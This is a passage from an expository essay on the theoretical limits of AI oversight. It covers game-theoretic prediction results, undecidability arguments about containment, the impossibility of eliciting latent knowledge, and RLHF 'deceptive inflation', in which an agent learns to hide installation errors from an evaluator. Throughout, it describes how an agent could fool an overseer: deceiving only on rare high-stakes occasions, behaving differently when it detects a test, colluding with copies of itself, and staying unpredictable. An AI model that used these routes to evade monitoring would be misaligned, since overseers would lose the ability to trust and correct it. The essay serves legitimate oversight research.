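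The reason is easiest to see for an agent that never randomises. Suppose the overseer starts by giving the agent's actual strategy a probability of 1 in 1,000. That strategy was certain to produce the agent's actions, so the probability she gave in advance to the whole sequence of actions must be at least 1 in 1,000. The sequence's probability at least halves each time she gives the agent's next action a probability of one half or less. Ten halvings would take it below 1 in 1,000, so this can happen at most nine times, however long the game lasts.

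Those errors can come arbitrarily late. An agent that files honest reports for 5,000 days and a false one on the next may surprise its overseer only once, on the day when a wrong prediction matters. The players also learn only about situations that arise. *Belief Learning*, a survey of this research, points out that a player may be badly wrong forever about how her opponent would respond to something she never does. An overseer who checks every report can learn to predict perfectly what the agent writes when she checks, and still be wrong about what it would write if she stopped.

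### A forecast that changes what it forecasts

The grain-of-truth condition is hard to meet. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, showed that in some very simple games perfectly rational players cannot both learn to predict each other, whatever they believe at the start.

Foster and Young use matching pennies as their example. Each day, A and B each turn a penny to heads or tails. If the pennies match, B buys A a prize, and otherwise A buys B one. An agent that hides a file in one of two folders while an overseer opens one of them is playing the same game, with the overseer as A. If the prize is always worth a dollar, the only equilibrium is for both to choose heads with probability one half. Neither can then predict the other's next penny, but both can predict the probabilities, which is all Foster and Young require.

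Now suppose the prize depends on how the pennies fall. It may be an ice cream cone, a milk shake, a coke or a bag of chips, and neither player knows how much the other likes each of these. B has been alternating and seems due to play tails, so A plans to play tails too. But if B is good at predicting A, she foresees this and plays heads, which makes A's forecast wrong. The same problem arises with any pair of forecasts that makes both players certain what to do. Both can therefore predict well only if at least one of them randomises.

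A perfectly rational player randomises only when both actions are worth exactly the same to her. Suppose B's payoffs are as follows:

| | A plays heads | A plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| **B plays heads** | −1.01 | 1.02 |
| **B plays tails** | 1.03 | −1 |

If B looks only one day ahead, she is indifferent between heads and tails only when she gives A's heads a probability of exactly 101/203, or about 0.4975. At 0.4976 she plays tails for certain. She bases her forecast on past play, and after ten days there are only 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible histories, so a given learning rule can produce at most that many forecasts. If her tastes could be any real numbers within some range, the probability that any of those forecasts exactly equals her point of indifference is zero. The same is true on every later day.

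Foster and Young's theorem also covers players who plan ahead. It applies to two-player games with finitely many actions in which one player's gain is the other's loss and every Nash equilibrium gives every action a positive probability. Before play begins, chance adds a small independent amount to each payoff, drawn from a continuous distribution between −λ/2 and λ/2. Both players know the distribution, but each sees only their own payoffs. They then play the resulting game forever. The theorem assumes that

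- both players optimise exactly, given their forecasts, and may discount the future at any rate;
- each player's forecasts come from a learning rule that uses only the actions both have observed.

A player "learns to predict" her opponent if the average squared difference between the probabilities she forecasts and those with which her opponent chooses tends to zero. If λ is small enough, then for all payoffs except a set of probability zero, it is certain that at least one player never learns to predict the other and that play does not come close to a Nash equilibrium.

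Foster and Young assume, for contradiction, that both players learn to predict each other. Both forecasts are then almost certain to be accurate throughout some long stretch of days. Either player can secure an expected payoff of roughly zero by tossing a coin each day, and the two payoffs add up to almost zero, so neither player can expect much more than zero. If one were nearly certain to play a particular action, the other would foresee it and win. Both must therefore randomise on every day of the stretch, so each must be indifferent between playing heads throughout and playing tails throughout. Foster and Young show that, if the stretch is long enough, the probability that the payoffs make a player indifferent between the two is zero.

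Young (2007), in *The Possible and the Impossible in Multi-Agent Learning*, calls this an uncertainty principle for strategic interactions. The principle does not determine which player fails to predict the other. For example, if the agent is permanently convinced that the overseer opens folder 1 on 60% of days, it will always put the file in folder 2, and she will soon learn to find it there.

The definition of learning is also more lenient than an overseer would want, because it requires only that the average error tend to zero. An overseer who is wrong on days 10, 100, 1,000 and so on meets this definition, even if the agent deceives her on exactly those days.

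The agent can be unpredictable without a source of randomness. *Belief Learning* explains how this works for players who look only one day ahead. Each player can choose without randomizing, based on their own exact payoffs, and still look random to an opponent who does not know those payoffs. The opponent learns more about the payoffs as play goes on, but never enough to work out the next action.

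### Beliefs that leave out the best response

The grain of truth can also fail when both players know the payoffs. In the two-folder game, suppose each player believes that the other chooses folder 1 with a fixed but unknown probability, and at first considers every value of that probability equally likely. If the other has chosen folder 1 on k of the first n days, the player's forecast for folder 1 on the next day is (k + 1)/(n + 2). The overseer opens the folder she thinks is more likely to hold the file, and the agent uses the folder it thinks she is less likely to open. A player whose forecast is exactly one half chooses folder 1.

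| Day | Her forecast that the file is in folder 1 | She opens | Its forecast that she opens folder 1 | It uses | Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | yes |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 | 2 | no |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1 | 3/4 | 2 | no |
| 4 | 2/5 | 2 | 4/5 | 2 | yes |
| 5 | 1/3 | 2 | 2/3 | 2 | yes |
| 6 | 2/7 | 2 | 4/7 | 2 | yes |
| 7 | 1/4 | 2 | 1/2 | 1 | no |
| 8 | 1/3 | 2 | 4/9 | 1 | no |

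Both players choose optimally given their beliefs, but each is wrongly convinced that the other chooses at random, without regard to the past. In the long run both forecasts approach one half, because the frequencies in this kind of learning converge to the equilibrium. Each day's choice is still certain, so the forecasts stay wrong by about one half.

Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, showed that a richer set of beliefs does not remove the problem. In the later version of his argument, each player anticipates some set of strategies, and we would like those sets to meet three conditions:

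- Learnability: if both players use anticipated strategies, each learns to predict the other.
- Richness: if a set contains a strategy, it also contains simple variations on it, such as the same strategy with the folders swapped. A set that contains a randomised strategy must also contain a deterministic one that always picks an action to which the randomised one gives a reasonable probability.
- Consistency: each player's set contains a best response to that player's own beliefs.

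The beliefs in the table satisfy learnability and richness but not consistency, because no best response chooses with a fixed probability. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2005) proves that for a large class of games, no beliefs satisfy all three conditions.

In the two-folder game, suppose the agent uses any deterministic strategy s in its set. By richness, the overseer's set contains the strategy that always opens the folder s is about to use, since this is the same program with a different final instruction. By learnability, an agent that uses s against this overseer eventually predicts her. It then expects her to find the file every day, although choosing the folder by coin toss would let it escape half the time. So s is not a best response. Randomised strategies cannot be best responses either, because if one were, the deterministic strategies it mixes would be too.

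The usual ways of limiting strategies by complexity all satisfy richness. If each player expects the other to remember at most the last five days, for example, a best response has to remember more than five. If each expects the other to use some strategy that a computer can carry out, no computer can carry out a best response.

Learnability fails if the overseer tries to anticipate every strategy. For any forecasting rule, there is an agent that uses folder 1 whenever the rule gives folder 1 a probability of at most one half, and folder 2 otherwise. Against this agent, the rule's forecast probability is off by at least one half every day. A real agent could behave this way if it had a copy of the overseer's forecasting program and saw the same data. The overseer should therefore keep the program secret or open folders at random, which finds the file half the time whatever the agent does.

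### Asking for less

Foster and Young's argument depends on players optimising exactly. In the example with B's payoffs, if B thinks A is equally likely to play heads or tails, she expects 0.005 from heads and 0.015 from tails. Tossing a coin therefore gives her an average of 0.005 a day less than always playing tails. If she does not mind such a small loss, she can randomise, and A can learn to predict that she does. *Belief Learning* reports that when players optimise only approximately, a version of the learning in the table converges to approximate equilibrium in every game where one player's gain is the other's loss.

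Nachbar's result still holds if players accept strategies slightly worse than the best, as long as the permitted loss is small enough. The two findings are compatible because Nachbar rules out only a theory in which broad, reasonable beliefs guarantee that rational players learn. He does not prove that players fail to converge, and players whose beliefs exclude what they themselves do can still end up predicting each other well.

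Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, weakens the learnability requirement instead. Nachbar requires players to be able to predict every anticipated strategy, including ones that no sensible opponent would use. Suppose two players each choose a side of a penny. Both get 2 if the first plays heads and the second tails, 1 if it is the other way round, and nothing if the pennies match. An opponent who always copies the first player does the most harm, but also gets nothing. Nachbar calls such an opponent an "evil twin". A rational opponent would not do this, so the first player does not need to be able to learn it.

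In matching pennies, by contrast, the strategy that hurts one player is the one the other wants to play, and Norman calls an opponent who uses it an "evil genius". The conflict between learning and optimising therefore remains in that game, at least if the players are impatient enough. It disappears in many games where the players gain by coordinating. One of Norman's examples is a coordination game in which each player knows a limit on how many past rounds the other's strategy can use.

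Whether an overseer can learn to predict an agent therefore depends on what the agent wants. If both gain when she understands it, they are playing something like a coordination game, and she can hope to learn its behaviour from its actions. But if the agent gains only when she is wrong, they are playing matching pennies.

Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, applies Norman's approach to language models, whose choices are partly random. In Kang's model, an agent draws one hypothesis about its opponent at random, in proportion to how probable it considers each, and plays a best response to that hypothesis. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the agent loses at most the probability that two such draws would differ. This probability is 0.18 if the agent assigns 0.9 and 0.1 to two hypotheses, and about 0.02 if it assigns 0.99 and 0.01.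 As the agents grow surer of each other's strategies, their choices become nearly optimal and play approaches an equilibrium.

However, each agent must choose from a finite list of hypotheses that includes the truth, and the theorem excludes games such as rock–paper–scissors and matching pennies. It therefore gives an overseer no assurance in the kind of game a deceptive agent would play.

### Agents that can reason about each other without end

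The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large set of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that same set. Small sets with this property are easy to find. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. When the game is repeated daily, one such set contains the strategies "cooperate until day t, or until the other defects, and then defect forever", for every t, together with the version that never defects first. Whatever probabilities a player gives to these strategies, one of them is a best response. But if we add tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last action, then for some probabilities no strategy in the set is a best response.

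Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, found a set that contains both every strategy a computer can carry out and the best responses to beliefs about the set. Their programs can consult a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "does this program output 1 with a probability above p?", even about programs that consult the oracle themselves. A program could therefore query the oracle about which of two outputs it is more likely to give, and then give the other one. The oracle avoids a paradox by answering such a question with the toss of a fair coin. The program then gives each output half the time, so neither answer is wrong.

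*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) extends the solution and gives a full proof for the repeated games that Kalai and Lehrer studied. In matching pennies, players who care little about the future end up choosing heads about half the time. Wyeth and colleagues also explain why their result does not contradict the impossibility results. Their set of strategies violates Nachbar's richness condition because some of its randomised strategies have no deterministic counterpart in the set. Foster and Young's argument fails because payoffs can no longer be arbitrary real numbers, and because the oracle can adjust the players' forecasts until two actions are worth exactly the same.

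If the players also have to learn which game they are in, a grain of truth is not enough to make them converge. Leike and colleagues describe two players of matching pennies who do not know the rules. One repeats heads, heads, tails, and the other always plays heads, so the first wins two thirds of the time. The second could do better, but both are almost sure that departing from their routine would forfeit all future rewards, so neither ever tries it. Players converge if they use Thompson sampling, in which a player repeatedly draws one hypothesis about the world at random and acts on it for a while. The random draws make players try actions they would otherwise avoid.

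An overseer can only approximate a reflective oracle, using an algorithm. Each of the algorithm's answers converges to the right one, but nobody can tell when it is close enough. All players must also use the same oracle, so that they resolve paradoxes in the same way. Wyeth and colleagues admit that this requirement is hard to justify, but suggest that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture.

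An AI overseer may be able to predict an agent better than the agent's past actions alone would allow if the two are copies of one system or share a base model. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) study agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. Such an agent can treat what it would do itself as evidence of what a similar agent will do. But by the same reasoning, two copies cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, since each expects the other to do as it does. An overseer that resembles the agent may therefore fail to report mistakes, even if it predicts the agent well, when both benefit from overlooking each other's mistakes.

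### What an overseer has besides past actions

Foster and Young assume that players learn only from observed actions, which fits human opponents well but AI systems badly. An overseer may be able to copy the agent, give the copy the same inputs, and see which folder it chooses before she opens one. If the choice is certain, as it usually is for Foster and Young's rational players, she can predict it from one run without learning from the agent's past actions. If the agent randomises, she can usually estimate its probability of choosing a given folder to within about three percentage points from 1,000 runs.

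Copies also help with the gap in Kalai and Lehrer's result. The overseer can place a copy in a situation where she seems to have stopped checking reports and see what it writes, while she keeps checking the real ones.

Predicting an agent by testing a copy of it works only if the agent cannot tell a test from a real occasion. It then has to treat every real occasion as a possible test, so the copy's behavior is good evidence of what the original will do. An agent that can tell the difference may behave differently when it is not being tested. The overseer must also be the only one who can run a copy. If the agent could run a copy of the overseer too, each would have to simulate the other simulating it, and neither simulation would ever finish.

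Another way to avoid the assumption is to read the agent's internal states. If B in the example assigns a probability of 0.6 to A playing heads, tails is worth about 0.22 to her and heads about −0.20. An observer who knew her forecast and preferences only roughly could predict that she will play tails. But when forecasts drift towards the point of indifference, as they do in the two-folder game, the observer needs increasingly precise readings to predict the choice.

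The assumption that payoffs are uncertain is more realistic, since nobody can specify exactly what a trained system values. Taken literally, though, it requires payoffs with infinitely many digits. If a computer stores four payoffs as 32-bit numbers, there are at most 2¹²⁸ combinations. Suppose the overseer considers them all equally likely and knows how an agent with each combination would act, and that none of these agents randomises. Then, by the halving argument, she can give the agent's actual choice a probability of one half or less at most 128 times. She is unlikely to know that much, and an agent that noticed her learning would have reason to start randomising, but the example shows that "never" in the theorem depends on payoffs having unlimited precision.

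Approximate optimisation describes both the overseer and the agent better than exact optimisation does, and it makes learning possible in more games. But the overseer gains little from this in the two-folder game. If she learns to predict an agent that randomises, she learns that each folder is equally likely, and she finds the file half the time. Copies of the agent cannot improve on that if the agent draws fresh random numbers when it acts. Copies help most with the agents that Foster and Young consider, whose next action is certain but cannot be worked out from the record of their past actions.

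All these theorems concern the long run of a game that repeats forever, but an agent may need to deceive its overseer only once. A record of honest reports on ordinary datasets contains no example of how the agent behaves when it could gain a great deal from a single false report. An overseer can supply some of the missing repetitions by staging the same high-stakes release a thousand times with copies of the agent before the real one, provided the copies believe the staged releases are real.

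## Impossibility proofs about AI programs and their training

An overseer who tests copies of an agent learns what it does in the situations she thinks to stage. Because an AI agent is a program that somebody built, she could also look for a general test that determines from any program's code whether it will ever file a false report, or for a training method certain to make agents honest. Several theorems limit both options.

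### A test for every program

Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that if a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others don't, then no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property. An algorithm can easily check a property of a program's text, such as whether it has at most 100 lines, but no algorithm can determine for every program whether it ever outputs the sentence "The data are sound".

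*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) shows that no test can tell, for every program and input, whether running the program will harm people. Given any program T, we can build a larger program that runs T in isolation, where it harms nobody, and then does something harmful. The larger program causes harm exactly when T halts, so a test for harm would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The same argument works for deception if we replace the harmful action with a false report that the overseer will believe.

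*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) gives a proof that includes an agent containing a copy of the overseer's test. The agent runs the test on its own code, then produces an unacceptable output if the verdict is "acceptable" and behaves well if the verdict is "unacceptable". The test is therefore wrong about this agent, unless it never reaches a verdict. In the two-folder game, the overseer could guard against such an agent by keeping her program secret, but secrecy doesn't help here because a test for every program has to be right about this one, even if nobody builds it.

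*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, objects that developers need to know about particular programs, not arbitrary ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is perfectly predictable, and engineers have proved that a whole operating system works as specified.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate this objection by assuming that a superintelligent machine can run any program it receives as input. For such a machine the question is undecidable even though its own code is fixed, because the inputs can be arbitrary programs. They argue that a machine limited to a restricted class of programs would be too weak for problems like epidemics and climate change. CSER replies that developers could build a very capable AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines, since the problems we want it to solve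 are not arbitrary. Many AI agents already write and run code, so the assumption is not far-fetched, but a time limit on that code would make it false.

Preventing harm can also be easier than predicting it. Alfonseca and colleagues require a decision before the program runs, but an overseer could let it run and block the harmful step. In their proof, that step is a single, recognisable operation that follows a subprogram T, so a monitor can block it without knowing whether T halts. The monitor fails if it cannot recognise the harmful step. Deception may cause this failure because a false report may look exactly like a true one.

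### Programs that always halt

Melo and colleagues accept that no test works for every program, and conclude that developers should build AI systems only from parts with proven properties. They emphasise halting. An ordinary neural network always halts because it carries out a fixed number of simple operations, such as additions and multiplications. If its input has L bits, one can run it on all 2ᴸ possible inputs and check each output with a "judge", a program that decides whether an output is acceptable for a given input. Whether the network always behaves acceptably is therefore decidable, but testing every input is far from practical. An input of only 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 65,536 has 1,600 bits, and 2¹⁶⁰⁰ has 482 digits.

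Their less demanding solution is to run the judge on each output as it appears and replace any output it rejects with a harmless default. This guarantees acceptable outputs from any program that halts, as long as the judge halts too.

The guarantee of halting can disappear when the network becomes part of an agent. A language model produces one token at a time, and nothing ensures that it will ever produce the token that ends its answer, so developers impose a maximum length. An agent calls the model repeatedly in a loop, which may have no limit. Melo and colleagues propose a global counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a certain number of steps. They also describe a reward with a time penalty that grows until the agent would lose more by continuing than it could gain. The counter is safer because it works even if the agent does not maximise the reward its developers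 specified.

Even if a program always halts, it may be impossible to decide whether it is always honest when its input has no length limit. Consider a program that receives a number n, runs T for n steps, and files a false report if T has halted by then and an honest one otherwise. This program always finishes, but it files a false report for some n exactly when T halts, so no algorithm can decide for every such program whether it is always honest. Checking all 2ᴸ inputs works because L is fixed. For an agent that converses with people or reads files, the limit has to cover everything it reads as well as the number of steps it takes.

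How to write the judge remains an unsolved problem. Melo and colleagues assume that one already exists, and they say that writing it is the main difficulty in practice. They also point out that halting makes it possible to decide whether a system is aligned, but the answer may be no. When an agent falsely reports that its dataset is sound, a judge can reject the report only if it can find the defect. If the overseer wrote the judge and does not know how to find the defect, the filter will let the false report through, and the system will still satisfy its formal guarantee.

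### Systems that grow or rewrite themselves

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) objects that the halting proposal helps with only one finite system at a time. Checking that a property holds for one such system is decidable, though PSPACE-hard in the worst case, but checking it for finite systems of every size is undecidable. This follows from a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. One can write a logical formula that describes a program's run from its first step to its last, and some finite structure satisfies the formula exactly when the program halts.

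The objection matters if an agent can acquire more memory or move to larger machines. Developers who fix the agent's size in advance and can enforce that limit need a proof only for the system they have built.

Gumbau Mezquita also claims that no algorithm can tell whether a system known to be safe will still be safe after it modifies its own code, and therefore that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting safety certificate. His theorem doesn't establish this. In his own example, a program counts as safe if it gives an output for every input, and after the modification it gives an output for only one. Anyone who knows that the program is safe now can predict that it won't be safe afterwards. The only difficulty is finding out whether it is safe now, which Rice's theorem already covers.

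Some modifications are unpredictable even when the current version of an agent is known to be safe, e.g., if the next version depends on the result of an arbitrary computation. But developers can restrict which modifications an agent may make. If it can rewrite everything except its output filter and its step counter, its behaviour can keep changing, but every version will still produce only outputs that the filter's judge accepts. The safety certificate therefore remains valid after each modification, but it doesn't guarantee safety if the judge accepts unsafe outputs.

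### Honest answers to questions nobody can check

If the overseer cannot write a judge that finds the defect, she might train the agent to report it. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu named this problem "eliciting latent knowledge" in 2021. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalized it and proved a limit on what training can guarantee.

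A causal influence diagram is a network of variables with arrows from causes to effects. Some variables describe the environment, some are the agent's decisions, and one is the utility that training rewards. An arrow from a variable to a decision means that the agent knows the variable's value when it decides.

The main example is an AI that answers questions about the weather. It receives a question and a report with measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed, then chooses an answer. Sunshine influences the measurements but does not appear in the report, so the agent can only infer it. The measurements are *observable* for the agent, and sunshine is *latent*. Sunshine is also latent for the developers, who have the same reports, so the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the utility. The developers can look up rainfall in the report and reward a correct answer, but they can reward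 an answer about sunshine only according to their own opinion.

Whether something is latent depends on the observer. Astronomers inferred Neptune's existence from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and the planet stopped being latent for Johann Galle when he saw it through a telescope in 1846. An AI may know more than its developers because it has more data or draws better conclusions from the same data.

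An answer is *truthful* if it is correct, and *honest* if it is the one the agent considers most probable. A football referee whose linesmen are right 99% of the time is honest when he repeats their call, even if it is wrong. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, truthful and honest answers are the same for an agent with enough ability and information to work out the right answer. Rewarding true answers might therefore seem a good way to get honest ones.

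The reward depends on an evaluator, who can only compare the agent's answer with her own best guess. An agent can therefore earn the maximum reward by predicting what she will accept. Friedl and colleagues call an agent that does this in every case an evaluation simulator.

Suppose the weather agent uses all three measurements, but the evaluators look only at temperature and rainfall and conclude that every warm, dry day was sunny. All the training reports come from places where this is true. After training, the agent also receives reports from a coast where the sea wind brings low cloud on warm, dry days, and it can infer the cloud from the wind.

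| Report | When it appears | Honest agent | Evaluation simulator | Evaluators' opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm, dry, calm | in training | sun | sun | sun |
| Cold, wet, calm | in training | no sun | no sun | no sun |
| Warm, dry, sea wind | only afterwards | no sun | sun | sun |

The proof compares the goal of giving the most probable answer with the goal of giving the answer that matches the evaluators' opinion. Both goals require the same answer on every training report, so an agent that always pursues the second goal gets full marks in training, as an honest agent does. If the training procedure depends only on the answers and the marks, and could produce any agent that gets full marks, then it could produce the simulator. On the coast, this agent still tells the evaluators that the sun is shining, even though they made no mistake in training.

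Adding coastal reports to the training data helps only if the evaluators judge them correctly. If they still apply their rule about warm, dry days, the honest agent loses marks and the simulator does not. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the agent can learn to predict the evaluators' mistakes, every agent that is optimal on the training objective is dishonest. Random mistakes do less damage, because if evaluators mark one answer in ten wrongly at random, the most probable answer still scores highest on average. An overseer may therefore do better to leave out hard cases than to include them with predictable errors in their evaluation.

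(The result about predictable mistakes assumes that the agent's answers affect nothing but its marks. It does not directly cover an agent whose report decides whether a dataset goes out. The result about perfect evaluators does not need this assumption.)

Whether the simulator deceives someone, in the sense of intentionally causing a false belief, depends on who receives its answer. An evaluator who has read "warm and dry" in the report already believes that the sun was shining, so the answer only fails to correct her. Someone who relies on the agent without having seen the report gets a false belief from the answer.

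### What the theorem on honesty leaves open

The paper's abstract states that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on behaviour produces an honest agent "with certainty". The theorem rules out only certainty and contains no probabilities, so a procedure that produced an honest agent in 999 of 1,000 training runs would not contradict it.

The formal version also requires the training strategy to be indifferent, meaning that, for all the developers know, it could produce any of the agents that get full marks. Real training procedures are not indifferent, because they reach some solutions more easily than others. If developers knew that theirs favoured honest agents, the theorem would not apply, even if they had examined only behaviour. But they would need evidence for this, and the procedure could favour simulators instead. In the weather example, the simulator needs only the rule about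 warm, dry days, while the honest agent has to understand what a sea wind does, so a procedure that favours simple solutions might well produce the simulator. With human evaluators and harder questions, predicting the evaluator may be more complicated than answering honestly.

The theorem also does not cover strategies that use the agent's internal states. The two weather agents give the same answers in training, but the simulator may still represent the cloud internally, and a method that could read this representation would expose the difference. However, if developers look for an internal signal that matches the correct answers on the training reports, a signal that means "the evaluators will say sun" matches as well as one that means "sun". They need some other reason to think they have found the right one.

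Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables. Dropping this assumption would make the overseer's problem harder, because it is unclear what an honest answer would be if the agent's concepts do not correspond to anything in human language.

### Feedback from an evaluator who sees only the log

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two pieces of behaviour and say which is better, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the agent learns to score highly on that model. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when the people see only part of the agent's behaviour, as is often the case. In the paper's model, an evaluator infers what happened from what she sees, and the more valuable she expects a piece of behaviour to be, the more likely she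 is to prefer it. With unlimited comparisons, RLHF then teaches the agent to maximise how good its behaviour looks to her.

Suppose an agent is supposed to install a software package, and the installation succeeds half the time. An evaluator reads the log. The agent can install the package normally, install it with a command that hides any error message, or skip it. A successful installation is worth 6, a failure with a visible error −5, a failure with a hidden error −6, and skipping 0. These values fit the results that Lang and colleagues report for their version of this example. If the log does not mention the package, the evaluator thinks the agent is equally likely to have skipped it or hidden a failure, so she values that log at 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (−6) = −3.

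| Choice | Actual value | Average overestimate | Average underestimate | Value as it looks to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install, errors visible | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Install, errors hidden | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Skip | 0 | 0 | 3 | −3 |

Installing with visible errors is the best choice, but hiding them looks better because a hidden failure looks like −3 instead of −6. RLHF therefore teaches the agent to hide errors. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the agent's behaviour looks better than the best behaviour would and that the evaluator overestimates it more than she would the best behaviour. Their definition does not require intent, so deceptive inflation is deception in the stricter sense only if the agent hides errors to influence what the evaluator believes.

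More suspicion would help here. If the evaluator thought that an empty log meant a hidden failure with a probability above 5/6, hiding errors would look worse to her than showing them. But suspicion can also cause a problem. Suppose that she puts the probability at 0.9 and that installation works only one time in ten. Skipping is now the best choice, with a value of 0, since a normal attempt is worth 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × (−5) = −3.9. But she sees skipping as a probable cover-up and values it at −5.4. The agent therefore learns to make attempts that fail nine times in ten, because they appear in the log. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, meaning that the agent gives up real value to keep the evaluator from underestimating it. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends a weekly meeting proving how much work he has done and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

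They prove that if the same events always produce the same observations, at least one of these two failures must occur whenever what looks best to the evaluator is not actually best. This is because, in each row of the table, the apparent value equals the actual value plus the overestimate minus the underestimate. If the agent's choice looks better than the best one but is actually worse, it must have a higher overestimate or a lower underestimate than the best one.

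The theorem assumes that the evaluator doesn't know how the agent chooses. If she knew exactly, and reasoned perfectly, her errors would cancel out on average. She would know that an agent that always hides errors never skips, so an empty log from it must mean a failure. Lang and colleagues consider such knowledge unrealistic, but the result means that anything she learns about the agent's habits from other sources improves her feedback. Their model also leaves out what the agent tells her, since her observations depend only on what has happened. An agent that can write its own summary of the log has more ways to mislead her.

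### Allowing for what the evaluator believes

If developers know what the evaluator believes when she sees an empty log, they can account for this when interpreting her feedback. Lang and colleagues tested this with a simulated evaluator in four cases where ordinary RLHF failed. The corrected method learned the best behaviour in three of them, though they attributed one of those successes to luck.

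In the remaining case, which has the probabilities in the table above, the agent still learned to hide errors. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent used the command that hides errors. The evaluator's preferences therefore reveal only the average value she places on these two outcomes, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. Her feedback is consistent with her loving successes achieved with the hiding command and disliking those achieved without it. Further comparisons cannot rule this out, so a learning algorithm may adopt this explanation and the agent may go on hiding errors. Lang and colleagues describe exactly when such ambiguity arises and prove that, where there is none, small mistakes about the evaluator's beliefs lead to only small mistakes about what she values.

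*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops the idea of interpreting feedback as a judgment of the behaviour the evaluator believes she saw. In a well-known case, a simulated robot hand seemed to grasp a ball because it had moved in front of it, and people rated it highly. Ordinary training rewards holding the hand in front of the ball. If developers knew that people believed they were seeing a grasp, they could conclude that people want the ball grasped. The paper represents such a belief by how strongly the evaluator thinks each relevant feature is present, which is more realistic than assuming a belief about every detail of the scene. Its evidence so far consists of theoretical toy examples, and using the method still requires finding out what the evaluator believes.

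Developers can also reduce the problem by fully inspecting some of the agent's work and combining the results with judgements based on the log, which take less effort. Lang and colleagues mention that the evaluator could also ask the agent about whatever the log does not show. She would then need an agent that answers honestly about things she cannot check, and Friedl and colleagues proved that feedback on the agent's answers alone cannot guarantee this.

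## Computer experiments with planners that mislead an observer

An overseer who cannot rely on an agent to answer honestly can still watch what it does and try to infer its plan. The theorems on planning and belief tracking mostly concern the hardest cases, so she can't use them to judge the difficulty of a typical one. Researchers have measured that difficulty by running specialised planners and small neural networks on test problems, mostly puzzles and maps with a few possible goals. The experiments did not use language models.

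### How long epistemic planners take

One standard test problem, Coin in the Box, can include a small case of concealment. *Scaling Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning through GNN-Derived Heuristics* (2025) describes a version with at least three agents in a room with a locked box. None of them knows whether the coin inside shows heads or tails, and one has the key. The goal may be for some agents to learn which side is showing while others remain ignorant.

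Bolander and colleagues ran their depth-bounded planner on this problem and several others, and compared it with a breadth-first search that does not limit the depth of its epistemic states. The depth-bounded planner was consistently faster. Both programs usually examined about the same number of states, so most of the speedup seems to have come from using smaller states.

They also designed a problem, Switches, that makes the difference easy to see. An agent has to turn on a row of switches, each in the presence of a different supervisor. Each supervisor sees only her own switch go on and believes that nothing happens the rest of the time.

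| Switches | Agents | Depth-bounded planner | Breadth-first search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 9 | 16 seconds | 5 minutes |
| 9 | 10 | 3 minutes | no plan after 30 minutes |

Because the goal concerns only the switches, the depth-bounded planner can work at depth 0, where every state shrinks to a single world. With eight switches on, the full state has ten worlds: the actual one, one for each supervisor's belief that only her own switch is on, and one where all the switches are off. Adding a ninth switch still makes the faster planner about eleven times slower, probably because it tries the switches in every order. The number of orders rises from 40,320 to 362,880.

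Much of this advantage would disappear if the agent were trying to deceive somebody. If the goal also required supervisor 1 to believe that switch 2 is off, for example, the planner would have to work at depth 1, where it could drop only one of the ten worlds.

Many planners have had trouble representing deception. Fabiano (2021), in *Comprehensive Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning*, wrote that existing languages for describing planning problems of this kind could not fully handle trust, dishonesty or deception. Some planners offered only a few fixed types of action, such as announcing a fact. Others required the user to specify how each action changes everybody's beliefs, so it was easy to leave something out. If an overseer forgets to specify that deleting a log changes what her deputy believes, the planner may find no deceptive plan even though one exists.

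### Inferring a destination from a route

Most experiments on misleading an observer leave out nested beliefs. The observer sees every move, knows the map, has a list of possible destinations, and tries to work out where the agent is going. In 2009 and 2010, Miquel Ramírez and Hector Geffner proposed a method for this called goal recognition as planning. It assumes that the agent prefers plans with lower costs. For each candidate goal, a planner computes the lowest cost of any plan that includes the observed actions, and subtracts the lowest cost of any plan that leaves out at least some of them. The lower the difference, the more probable the goal.

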